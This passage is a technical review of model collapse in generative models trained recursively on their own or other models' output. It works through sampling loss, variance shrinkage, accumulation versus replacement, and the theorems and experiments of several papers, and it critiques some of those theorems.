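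The result depends on learners choosing at random from the posterior. If they always choose the most probable language, they choose whichever one the single word they hear favours, and the chain ends with A and B equally common. If the prior for A were 95% instead, they would choose A whatever they heard, and B would vanish immediately. Ridge regression also chooses the most probable option. Its solution is the most probable function under a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so without an anchor, the chain moves to the peak of that prior, which is zero. A chain that sampled from the posterior would eventually produce functions with the full variance of the prior but no connection to the original data.

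Human learners show a similar pattern. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. The answers converged on an upward-sloping straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with. The paper also cites evidence of similar dynamics in learners that use gradient-based training instead of Bayesian calculations.

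Neural networks can amplify a shared preference too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes experiments in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik ran chains of 300 generations, with ten small networks in each. The networks learned quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Monotone quantifiers were already easier for individual networks to learn. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true when the number rises, but "an even number of" is not. The chains began with random quantifiers, and the preference for monotone ones grew over the generations. The networks had no explicit prior, so the experiment supports the general idea that a shared bias grows, but not the exact end point that Griffiths and Kalish derived.

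## What is lost when the student sees only samples

The learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chains changed the language because they shared a preference. A chain can also lose information without such a preference, because each student sees only a finite sample of its teacher's output. The risk is greatest under replacement, because no data from outside the chain is available to restore what a sample missed.

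### How a rare output disappears

Suppose a teacher produces an output with probability 0.001 and the student trains on 1,000 samples. The chance that the output never appears in those samples is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. The simplest student gives each output a probability equal to its share of the samples. If the output is missing, this student never produces it, so no later student can learn it.

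Averaging over many chains hides this loss. The output appears once per sample on average, so its expected probability stays at 0.001 in every generation. After ten generations, about 84% of such chains have lost the output, and its average probability in the other 16% has risen to 0.0063, which keeps the overall average at 0.001. A developer usually has only one chain, and that chain has probably lost the output.

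*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* shows that whether an output survives depends mainly on how many times it occurred in the original data. For large data sets and students that learn by counting, its formula gives the following chances of losing an output.

| Copies in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 18% | 82% |
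| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 14% |

The chance that a word or phrase has been lost reaches 50% after roughly three times as many generations as it had copies at the start, so a phrase with 1,000 copies would probably last for thousands of generations. But around half of the distinct words in a typical text collection occur only once, and each of those has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

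If the chain runs long enough, only one output remains. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the chance that a particular output is the one left equals its original probability. In the cat example, 60% of chains would eventually end with only "mat", 30% with only "sofa" and 10% with only "roof".

Overall variety declines much more slowly than rare outputs disappear. If each generation has n samples, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n per generation, on average. With 1,000 samples, this chance falls by about 10% in 100 generations, by which time an output that started with one copy has almost certainly disappeared.

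Soft labels avoid this problem, because a student that copies them exactly keeps the output's probability at 0.001 even if the output never appears in a sample. This protection fails if the developer stores only the teacher's largest probabilities. Keeping the top two in the cat example would remove "roof" immediately. Soft labels also cover only the contexts in the training set. If the teacher also generates those contexts, any subject that happens to be missing from them gets no labels.

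Neural language models normally give every possible word a probability above zero and can generalise from similar examples, so an output missing from one sample may still return later. However, the student must estimate its probability from other examples, and if each generation's data replaces the previous data, no later data can correct a bad estimate.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

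For continuous data, the standard example is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each generation draws n numbers from the latest curve and fits the next curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The new mean is the sample average, m, and the new variance is the average squared distance from m.

This variance is too small on average, because m lies in the middle of the sample and the numbers are therefore closer to it than to the true mean:

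Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ², and the second has an expected value of σ². Dividing the difference by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². With n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its variance per generation on average, so 37% remains on average after 100 generations.

Meanwhile, the mean wanders. Each new mean misses the last one by a random amount whose variance is 1/n of the curve's current variance. Adding up these steps gives an expected squared displacement of

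(1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵍ) σ²

after g generations, or 63% of σ² in this example. The variance that the curves lose is exactly the variance that their centres gain. If someone pooled the outputs of many independent chains, the pool would still have the original variance, even though each chain had become narrower.

Statisticians often correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the variance, averaged over many chains, constant across generations, but the variance in a typical chain still shrinks.

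| Variance estimate | Average variance left | Median variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (divide by n) | 37% | 13% |
| Unbiased (divide by n − 1) | 100% | 36% |

In a typical chain, the variance shrinks even when each estimate is unbiased, because percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends at 99% of its starting value. Maximum likelihood estimates are also biased downward, which roughly doubles the speed of the shrinkage. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates have this effect for several common distributions and proposes a method of removing the bias from neural generators.

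Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the fitted variance goes to zero with probability one, while the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The growth in distance depends on the estimator. With maximum likelihood and a normal original distribution, the expected squared distance levels off at 2σ², where σ² is the original variance. Half of this comes from the shift in the mean and half from the lost spread. Maximum likelihood therefore gives a smaller expected distance than unbiased estimation, but the variance shrinks faster.

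*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* proves that the time for the variance to fall below a given threshold grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples per generation, and finds a similar rate for a mixture of two bell curves. With unbiased estimates and a million samples per generation, the typical variance would take about 690,000 generations to halve.

### Settings that favour likely outputs

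Most developers sample from their models with settings that make likely outputs even more likely, because these outputs tend to look better. This can reduce variety far more than drawing a finite number of samples does.

Language models often generate text at a temperature below 1, such as the 0.7 in Zhang's TinyStories chains. At 0.7, the probabilities in the cat example change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.69, 0.26, 0.05). If each student learns the resulting distribution exactly and then generates its own text at 0.7, the fifth student assigns 98.4% to "mat", 1.6% to "sofa" and 0.002% to "roof". More samples would not help, since this calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

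*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studies the equivalent for bell curves, multiplying the variance by a factor below 1 before drawing each sample. With a factor of 0.7 and unbiased estimates, the average variance falls to 17% of its original value after five generations and 3% after ten. The mean hardly moves, because its steps shrink as the curve narrows. With n = 100, it typically moves only about 0.15 of the original standard deviation in total. The outputs therefore stay close to the original centre and look plausible, but they become nearly identical.

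### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested replacement on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations formed a new data set of the same size, on which they trained the next model. They repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

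In one version of the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and only the first model trained on original text. They describe the damage as a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since it started at 34. In the other version, training lasted ten epochs, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and the damage was minor. Because the training time also changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

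The generated text contained more and more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Many outputs repeated phrases, so the researchers tried penalising repetition, but this made performance worse, doubling the perplexity compared with the original.

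The experiment shows that its procedure degrades a model, but not how much of the damage came from finite samples. The researchers generated text with beam search, which discards rare continuations by design. They also took the prompts from the original articles in every generation, so real text still influenced the chain even when the training set contained none.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on 70,000 photographs of faces reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and a diffusion model on the MNIST digits. They trained every generation from scratch and, after the first, used only images generated by the previous model. They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that the generator can match. They also measured Fréchet inception distance (FID).

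| Sampling | Quality (precision) | Variety (recall) | Distance from real images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Biased towards typical images | Rose | Fell faster | Rose |

These trends appeared within five generations. In longer runs with unbiased sampling, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation, and the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. With biased sampling, the digits stayed realistic, but by the tenth generation they had narrowed to a single set of ten digits and recall had fallen to zero. The biased case closely matches the narrowing bell curve.

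Finite sampling alone is a less convincing explanation for the damage seen with unbiased sampling. A bell curve refitted to 70,000 samples in each generation would lose less than 0.01% of its variance in five generations. A large network has a larger sampling error because it has to estimate far more from the same number of images. But the cross-hatching looks like a systematic error, and Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that it may result from the network's design.

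### Later experiments on language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model already trained on a large body of human text. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) instead describes language models trained from scratch in each generation, on a task where quality and variety can both be scored unambiguously. According to *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*, the variety of these models' output eventually collapsed to a single point.

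In *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, Chen (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned distilgpt2, a compact version of GPT-2, on text that it wrote from a fixed set of short prompts such as "The" and "In". When the model always chose the most likely next word, its output became repetitive. When it sampled from the 20 most likely words at temperature 0.7, it kept some variety, but its perplexity on real text rose sharply, so a model can keep producing varied text even as it fits the real distribution less well.

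The prompts make it hard to tell why perplexity rose. Text that begins with "The" or "In" covers only a small part of what the model originally learned, and fine-tuning continued from the same weights. Some of the rise may therefore be ordinary forgetting of subjects the model was no longer trained on.

Chen also ran a generative adversarial network on MNIST for 60 generations. Its training losses stayed low throughout, but a separate classifier showed that the variety of digits had collapsed, and by the end the images were indistinguishable blurs. The losses gave no warning because they compared the generator with its current training data, which had degenerated too.

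The largest model in these experiments was Llama-2 7B. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and then replaced the data with generated text in each generation. The KL divergence from the starting model grew to about 0.014g² nats after g generations. At that rate it would be 0.06 nats after two generations and 1.4 after ten.

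Such quadratic growth is typical of systematic errors, not random ones. Guo's measurements therefore suggest that a systematic error, such as one from the training procedure or the sampling settings, caused most of the damage. If so, a larger sample would help only to the extent that it reduced that error.

### When replacement need not do harm soon

With a fixed sample size, the simple chains above eventually degenerate, but large samples can delay this for a very long time. Increasing the sample size with each generation can prevent it. Under Xu and colleagues' rule for unbiased estimates, the sample size grows slightly faster than linearly, so the thousandth generation would need somewhat more than ten times as many samples as the hundredth.

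*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid this growth with a neural network that selects which samples to keep, so that each new estimate moves closer to the truth. The paper states that the error then vanishes even with a constant sample size, but its proof assumes that the noise in each generation shrinks to zero, which the paper justifies by a growing sample size. With constant noise, the filter could keep the chain near the truth but would not make the error vanish, just as an anchored chain with random errors settles at some distance from its base teacher.

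Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, need much slower growth, but their chain accumulates data instead of replacing it. Each generation adds n new samples and fits the next model to all the data so far by maximum likelihood. They prove that the model after g generations is probably close to the truth if n is at least a constant times

(ln g + 1)² · ln²(7dg/δ),

where d is the number of parameters and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The KL divergence from the truth is then at most a constant times ln(4d/δ)/n, however small the share of real data has become.

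The required sample size rises slowly with the number of generations g because the formula contains only logarithms of g. With 1,000 parameters and δ = 0.05, a chain of 10,000 generations needs about 5.4 times as many samples per generation as a chain of 100. Under replacement, the sample size would have to grow more than a hundredfold over the same range. Barzilai and Shamir's result does not cover training that discards the old data.

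It also requires well-behaved models:

- A small change in the parameters changes the log-probabilities smoothly.
- Every parameter setting allows the same set of outputs.
- The data contain enough information to distinguish nearby parameter settings.

Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately, but they do not prove it for a particular language model.

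Some such conditions are necessary, because success in one generation does not guarantee success in the next. For any fixed sample size, Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong. In another family, the chain eventually fails at every sample size, and larger samples can delay the failure by arbitrarily little. Both failures occur even though maximum likelihood works well on real data and the original data remain in the training set.

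### Does entropy always contract?

Chen proposes a general law that covers language models, image generators and reinforcement learning. Without an outside source of variety, which Chen calls an entropy reservoir, entropy supposedly decays exponentially until the system collapses. For m samples per generation and exact learning, the theorem says that

expected new entropy ≤ (1 − a) · (old entropy) + a · ln m,

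where a = 1/(1 + m). Over many generations, this limits the expected entropy to ln m.

The limit is true but very weak. A sample of m items contains at most m different outputs, so a student that learns by counting has entropy of at most ln m after one generation. In the cat example with 1,000 samples, ln m is 6.9 nats, but a distribution over three words has at most 1.1 nats. The theorem is therefore consistent with this chain keeping all its variety forever, even though the chain is certain to end with one word. Chen acknowledges that the theorem does not establish collapse to a single output.

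A further proposition, that the gap between the expected entropy and ln m shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − a in every generation, is false. With two equally likely outputs and m = 2, the starting entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This already equals ln m, so if the proposition were true, the expected entropy would stay there. But half of all samples contain the same output twice and so have zero entropy, which lowers the expected entropy to 0.35.

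Chen's treatment of imperfect learning also has a gap, because it requires the slope of the entropy function to change at a limited rate. For Shannon entropy, that rate grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, which is what happens when rare outputs disappear.

When each student learns by counting m samples from its teacher, the chance that two of its outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/m in each generation, so it decays exponentially to zero.

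### Does the damage grow quadratically?

Guo offers a theorem as well as an experiment. For a bell curve under replacement, it states that the expected total variation distance from the original after g generations is at least

1 − exp(−g²d / (128πn)),

where n is the smallest sample size in any generation and d is the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 for a single bell curve. With n = 10,000 and g = 2,000, the distance would have to be at least 0.63.

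The chain fitted by maximum likelihood provides a direct check. With an original mean of 0 and variance of 1, the KL divergence from the latest curve to the original is

½(variance + mean² − 1 − ln variance).

The expected variance and the expected squared mean add up to 1, so only the logarithm contributes to the expected divergence. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 2/n per generation on average, so the expected divergence after g generations is about g/n, or 0.2 nats here. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected total variation distance is at most √(0.2/2), or 0.32. Guo's claimed minimum is about twice this upper bound. Unbiased variance estimates give the same result.

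The proof sketch contains two mistakes. It adds a roughly constant contribution from each of g generations but obtains g² instead of g, on the grounds that errors compound. It then uses Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to turn the KL divergence into a lower bound on distance, but both inequalities give upper bounds.

The formula also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' result. Because it depends only on the smallest sample in the chain, it predicts complete divergence no matter how fast later samples grow.

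The Llama-2 run doesn't support the theorem either. With 52,000 samples per generation and Guo's estimate of 48 effective dimensions, the formula requires a distance of only 0.0002 after ten generations, far too little to explain a divergence of 1.4 nats. The curve and the formula share the factor g², but systematic errors can account for that factor in the experiment.

Guo is right that a bell curve eventually diverges completely from the original when each generation's data replaces the last and the sample size stays fixed. But with a million samples per generation, the formula predicts severe damage after about 20,000 generations, while the direct calculation gives a figure closer to a million generations.

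## How much original data is enough

A developer who keeps some original data in the loop must decide how much to keep and whether it has to be fresh. One option is to put the same share of new real data into every training set. Another is to accumulate data across generations, so that the original share shrinks towards zero. If the copying errors are random, accumulation leaves the chain of models closer to the truth than a constant 10% share of fresh data does.

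### Why the error stays bounded under accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression, building on Dohmatob and colleagues' earlier analysis of replacement. The original data consist of T inputs with d variables each, and their labels follow a true linear rule plus random noise. Each new generation of data has the same inputs, but its labels are the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise of the same size.

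Let w₀ be the true coefficients and w_g the coefficients that generation g learns. The noise in generation g's labels would, on its own, shift a fit by some amount e_g. These shifts are independent, average zero and have the same expected squared size, v. Under replacement, each model copies its predecessor and adds its own shift:

w_g = w_{g−1} + e_g.

The squares of independent errors add, so the expected squared error after g generations is g·v.

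Under accumulation, model g trains on g batches of labels. Because every batch has the same inputs, the fit to all of them together is the average of the separate fits. The previous model is already the average of the first g − 1, which gives

w_g = ((g − 1)/g) · w_{g−1} + (1/g) · (w_{g−1} + e_g) = w_{g−1} + e_g/g.

Each new shift counts for only 1/g of its size, because the new batch is only 1/g of the data. The expected squared error is therefore

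v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times v. With independent, normally distributed inputs, v is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For 10 variables and 111 examples, the first model's error is 0.1σ². After 100 generations, it is 10σ² under replacement and 0.16σ² under accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether the amount of data alone explains the difference. They trained generation g on g times as many examples, all from the latest model. The error is then v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/g), which grows roughly as the logarithm of g. The extra data slow the growth, but the number of examples must increase faster than in proportion to g to keep the error bounded. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' rule for unbiased estimates.

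### Other models and systematic errors

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the factor π²/6 from linear regression to a broad family of statistical models that includes logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The factor applies to both the squared error and the expected KL divergence from the truth. By Dey and Donoho's efficiency measure, a model trained on accumulated data is at least as accurate, after any number of generations, as one trained on 61% of the original data alone. When each generation's data replaces the previous data, the equivalent figure after g generations is 1/g, or 1% after 100.

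Their proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that its estimates behave like averages over the data, as maximum likelihood estimates do in large samples. The proof also holds the number of generations fixed while the sample size goes to infinity, so it guarantees nothing about an endless chain with a fixed sample size. For endless chains, Barzilai and Shamir's bound requires slowly growing samples.

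Both results also assume that the errors average zero. If every fit is off by the same amount b, the recursion becomes w_g = w_{g−1} + b/g, and the distance from the truth is b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/g). That is 2.9b after 10 generations and 5.2b after 100. So under accumulation, systematic error grows without limit, but very slowly. Under replacement, it reaches 100b after 100 generations. With a constant 10% share of fresh real data, it levels off at 10b, which accumulation would take about 12,000 generations to reach.

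This slow growth depends on adding about the same amount of generated data each time. If each generation instead adds twice as much data as already exists, every new batch makes up two-thirds of the training set, and a constant bias b moves the model a further 2b/3 from the truth each generation. This could explain a 2023 image experiment by Martínez and colleagues, in which quality fell quickly even though the old data stayed in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the failure seemed to occur only when each generation added twice the existing total.

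### Experiments on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens. Each generation of models produced a new data set of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, in nats per token.

| Model and sampling temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement |
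|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters, temperature 1 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By generation 10, the GPT-2 chains trained with replacement had reached 2.91 at temperature 1 and 9.85 at temperature 0.3. With accumulation, lowering the temperature made almost no difference over four generations, even though it introduces a strong systematic error.

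One replacement chain used training sets as large as those under accumulation. Its loss in generation 4 was 2.18, compared with 1.74 when the old data was included. This comparison is the most informative of the set because both models took the same number of training steps. The slight improvement over generation 1 is harder to interpret because later models in the accumulation chains trained for more steps, which alone could have lowered their loss. The runs were also short, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, which use simple language that a small model can imitate well.

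A diffusion model learned to predict the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, starting with 40,000 examples. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant when generated shapes were added to the earlier data. When generated shapes replaced the earlier data, the loss jumped in the first generation trained on them and then rose little further, unlike the steady growth in linear regression.

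The image experiment trained variational autoencoders on photographs of celebrities' faces. These models compress each picture into a short code, learn to rebuild the picture from it, and generate new pictures from random codes. Under replacement, the models eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces varied in major ways such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. When the researchers gave the same model a real photograph of someone wearing glasses or a hat, it rebuilt those details accurately. They suggest that the model can still represent the details but has moved them to codes it rarely draws.

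The calculation with a constant bias predicts a slow rise, and autoencoders plausibly have such a bias because they tend to blur fine detail each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open. Dey and Donoho saw a similar pattern when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images using features from four existing networks. The test loss also rose under accumulation, but more slowly than under replacement.

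### Accumulation with a fixed training budget

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute in every generation. A developer with a fixed compute budget might instead train on a random sample of constant size drawn from that data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collapse or Thrive?* with bell curves, smoothed density estimates and fine-tuned language models. Test loss rose gradually, whereas it rose rapidly when each generation's data replaced the earlier data.

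Dey and Donoho simulated the same procedure for estimating the centre of a bell curve. After 100 generations, the error appeared to have levelled off at more than π²/6 times the first model's error, but they could not tell whether it was still growing slowly.

A direct calculation suggests that the total error does level off. The accumulated data in generation g are centred on the average of the truth and all the earlier estimates. The next model estimates that centre with a sampling error r_g, whose expected square is v. Its output then moves the centre of the accumulated data by r_g/(g + 1). If the sampling errors were independent, the total error would again approach 1.645v. But the random samples overlap, so the same unrepresentative examples shift several models in the same direction. The correlation between two samples is 1 divided by the later generation's number. Together, these correlations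 add another 1.29v, so for large samples the limit is (π²/2 − 2)v, or about 2.93v.

The table compares the options, assuming random errors and n examples per batch. Errors are multiples of the first model's.

| Training set in generation g | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| n examples from the latest model | 10 | 100 | None |
| g × n examples from the latest model | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
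| n examples, 10% of them fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| n random examples from all data so far | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All data so far (g × n examples) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With the same budget of n examples, sampling from the accumulated data does better than including 10% fresh real data. By generation 100, only about 1% of the sample is original, but much of the rest comes from early models. A larger share of fresh data would reverse the order. At 50%, the limit is 1.3.

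### Using the same original data again and again

A chain can also stay stable without receiving new real data or keeping the output of earlier models. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop that keeps all n original examples and adds λn examples from the latest model. Each generation continues training from its predecessor's weights. The anchor weight is α = 1/(1 + λ), so equal amounts of original and generated data (λ = 1) give α = 0.5.

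Their main theorem says that the chain converges to the best model its design allows if

λ · (1 + Lu/c) < 1/2.

Here u is the distance between the real data and that best model, c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and L measures how much this sharpness can vary between examples. The condition means that the model must be able to represent the data well and the training set must contain enough original data. The chain must also start close enough to the best model, so the first round of training must go well.

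Even if the model can represent the data perfectly, so that u = 0, the condition requires λ to be below 1/2, which means more than two-thirds of the training set must be original. The paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1, but the theorem supports only 1/2.

The theorem assumes unlimited samples. For a finite sample of size n, Bertrand and colleagues prove that the chain probably stays near the best model, at a distance that depends on the optimisation error and on a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. The proof assumes that a larger sample brings the learned parameters closer to their ideal values. They acknowledge that this is a relatively strong assumption. It is stronger than assuming that a larger sample improves the model's predictions.

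They also point out that the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. For the mean of a bell curve, it is far too strict. With unlimited samples, each generation multiplies the distance from the truth by 1 − α, which equals λ/(1 + λ). This is below 1 for every λ, whereas the theorem's own factor, λ/(1 − λ), is below 1 only for λ < 1/2. With finite samples, the expected squared error settles at

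1 + λ/(1 + 2λ)

times the first model's error. That is 1.33 times for equal amounts of original and generated data, and it stays below 1.5 however much generated data the developer adds. The original sample's own error remains in all generations, because no new data arrive to correct it.

The image experiments also tested values of λ beyond the guaranteed range. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model remained stable for every λ from 0 to 1, so a training set with half original data was enough. On 70,000 small photographs of faces, the same method was stable for λ below 0.5. At λ = 1, the distance from the real images (FID) could grow, but the generated faces still looked about as good as those from a model that kept training on real images only. With no original data, every chain got steadily worse.

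Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays degradation. Bertrand and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule. But Alemohammad and colleagues trained each generation from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues continued training from a good model, which may itself keep later generations stable.

### Why a small synthetic share can still stop progress

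*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, concludes that if a small, fixed share of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop improving the model. In their review, Xie and Hu cite the finding that larger models tend to amplify the damage.

A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to estimate a quantity from n measurements, each with a variance of σ². A share s of the measurements comes from a faulty source that is too high by b on average. The expected squared error is then

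σ²/n + (s·b)².

The first term vanishes as n grows, but the second does not. If s = 1% and b = σ, the bias makes up 1% of the error at 100 measurements, half at 10,000, and 99% at a million. At a million, removing the faulty 1% of the measurements would make the error about 100 times smaller.

This question concerns scale in a single round of training, with a synthetic source of fixed quality. Bertrand and colleagues study many generations, where the synthetic source is the chain's own latest model. In their idealised case with unlimited data, that model gets closer to its best version in each generation, so b shrinks along with the error. Stability does not mean the generated data helped. A chain may stay within 1.33 times the first model's error forever, while a developer who spent the same effort collecting real data would have a much better model.

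The π²/6 result is compatible with strong collapse for a similar reason. If every generation, including the first, has ten times as much data, the error of every model in the chain falls tenfold, because the generators are more accurate too. But if the generators stay the same and only the final model's training set grows, that model's error eventually stops falling.

The result that matters to a developer therefore depends on where the synthetic data come from. Old machine-written text on the web doesn't improve when a company trains a larger model, so the fixed-quality analysis is closer to that case. However, the floor it describes may be too low for any practical training run to reach. In the example, reducing the share from 1% to 0.1% would lower the floor by a factor of 100, and the bias would match the random error only at a million measurements.

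### Sampling temperature and the required ratio

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how much human data a chain needs when it also samples at a temperature other than 1. Their model samples from a fixed list of outcomes. At each step, they add some generated examples and μ times as many fresh human examples to the training set, and keep all earlier data. The human share of the new data is α = μ/(1 + μ).

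Each new batch is a smaller part of the total than the last, so the model changes more and more slowly. In the long run, its probabilities θ follow a smooth path, described by an equation of motion:

dθ/dt = (τ(θ) − θ) + μ(h − θ) + error.

Here h is the human distribution and τ(θ) is the model's sampling distribution after temperature is applied. The first term pulls the model towards its own temperature-adjusted output, the second pulls it towards the human data, and the third accounts for imperfect training.

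The chain converges to the distribution that satisfies θ = αh + (1 − α)τ(θ). At temperature 1, τ(θ) equals θ, so this is the human distribution. Lower temperatures shift it toward the more common words. If people continue the cat sentence with frequencies of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a chain that samples at temperature 0.7 and receives equal amounts of human and generated text settles at about (0.70, 0.23, 0.06). With nine human examples for each generated one, it settles at (0.61, 0.29, 0.09). Human data can therefore prevent the chain from collapsing to a single word, but the chain still understates the rare ones.

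Earlier work by two of the same researchers, Gharesifard and Tabuada, used straight-line (Euclidean) distance to measure how close the chain gets to this resting point. When there are many outcomes, that distance can be tiny even between completely different distributions. Suppose one distribution spreads its probability evenly over half of a million outcomes, and another spreads it evenly over the other half. The two don't overlap, but the straight-line distance between them is only 0.002. The Fisher–Rao distance, which is the arccosine of Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), has its maximum value of π/2 whenever two distributions don't overlap, however many outcomes there are.

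The proof tracks the KL divergence from the model to the resting point, V = KL(θ‖θₑ). The later model comes first here, the reverse of the order in D(S). Marchi and colleagues split the rate of change of V into three contributions. The pull of the data shrinks V at a rate of at least (1 + μ)V. The temperature setting can push the model away, and training errors add a further push. If μ is large enough for the pull to exceed the push from temperature, V falls exponentially until only an amount due to training errors is left. The Fisher–Rao distance also becomes small, because it is at most (π/2)√V.

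The ratio this requires is enormous. If δ is the human probability of the rarest outcome, the condition at temperature 1 requires

μ > 2/δ².

For the cat sentence, where "roof" has a probability of 0.1, this means more than 200 human examples for each generated one. An outcome with a probability of one in a million would require more than two trillion. The earlier straight-line analysis required a ratio above 1/δ, which is just over a million for the same outcome.

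No developer could meet these ratios, but the theorem does not show that a chain with less human data would fail. The paper's abstract speaks of the minimum rate of human data required to prevent collapse, while the theorem proves only that the stated amount is sufficient. At temperature 1, we can see directly how far this is from necessary. The first term of the equation of motion disappears, leaving

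dθ/dt = μ(h − θ)

if there are no training errors. The model then converges to the human distribution for any μ above zero, even one human example per million generated ones, though the smaller μ is, the longer it takes.

The two-trillion figure arises because the proof replaces the push from temperature with an upper bound that gets very loose when some outcomes are rare. At temperature 1, the exact push cancels only one part of the pull, and the remainder, which is proportional to μ, is always enough for training to converge. The cat chain at temperature 0.7 also settles with a ratio of 1, although the proof's sufficient ratio is in the hundreds.

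Training errors make rare outcomes harder to protect. To guarantee that no outcome disappears, the proof requires μδ to exceed the largest possible error in any one probability. With errors of up to 0.0001 and an outcome whose probability δ is one in a million, μ would have to exceed 100. This condition is only sufficient, but a persistent error large enough to outweigh the human data could still eliminate the outcome.

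### When several models learn from one another

Text on the web comes from many models, and a company may train on the output of its competitors as well as its own. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Sources that never change, such as a supply of real data or a frozen model, are stable. All other models retrain every round.

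Whether a model collapses depends only on which sources it learns from, directly or through other models. Wu and colleagues prove that if a group of models learn from one another but receive nothing, even indirectly, from a stable source, all of them collapse, and so does any model that learns from them directly or through others. The remaining models do not collapse, even those that train only on generated data, as long as every chain of sources behind them leads back to a stable source.

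Even a large share of real data may not protect a model from collapse. In one example, a model trains on a mixture of real data and the output of a closed group of three other models. It collapses even if 99% of the mixture is real, because the group's error grows without limit and a fixed fraction of that error always reaches the model.

How soon inherited error matters depends on the share of data a model takes from the group. If the group's error after g generations is g times the first model's, a model that takes 1% of its data from the group inherits about 0.0001g times the first model's error, because errors are squared. The inherited error would equal the first model's after 10,000 generations, or after only four if the share were 50%. Both cases count as collapse under Wu and colleagues' definition, which sets no time limit.

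Adding one connection to a network of models can make their errors much larger. In simulations of linear regression, logistic regression and a more complex model, one of five connected models stayed frozen after its initial training. After 50 rounds, every model's error was less than five times that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. When the frozen model instead began learning from one of the others, errors exceeded ten times that benchmark within a few rounds. The largest passed 80 times by round 50, even though one of the models received real data throughout.

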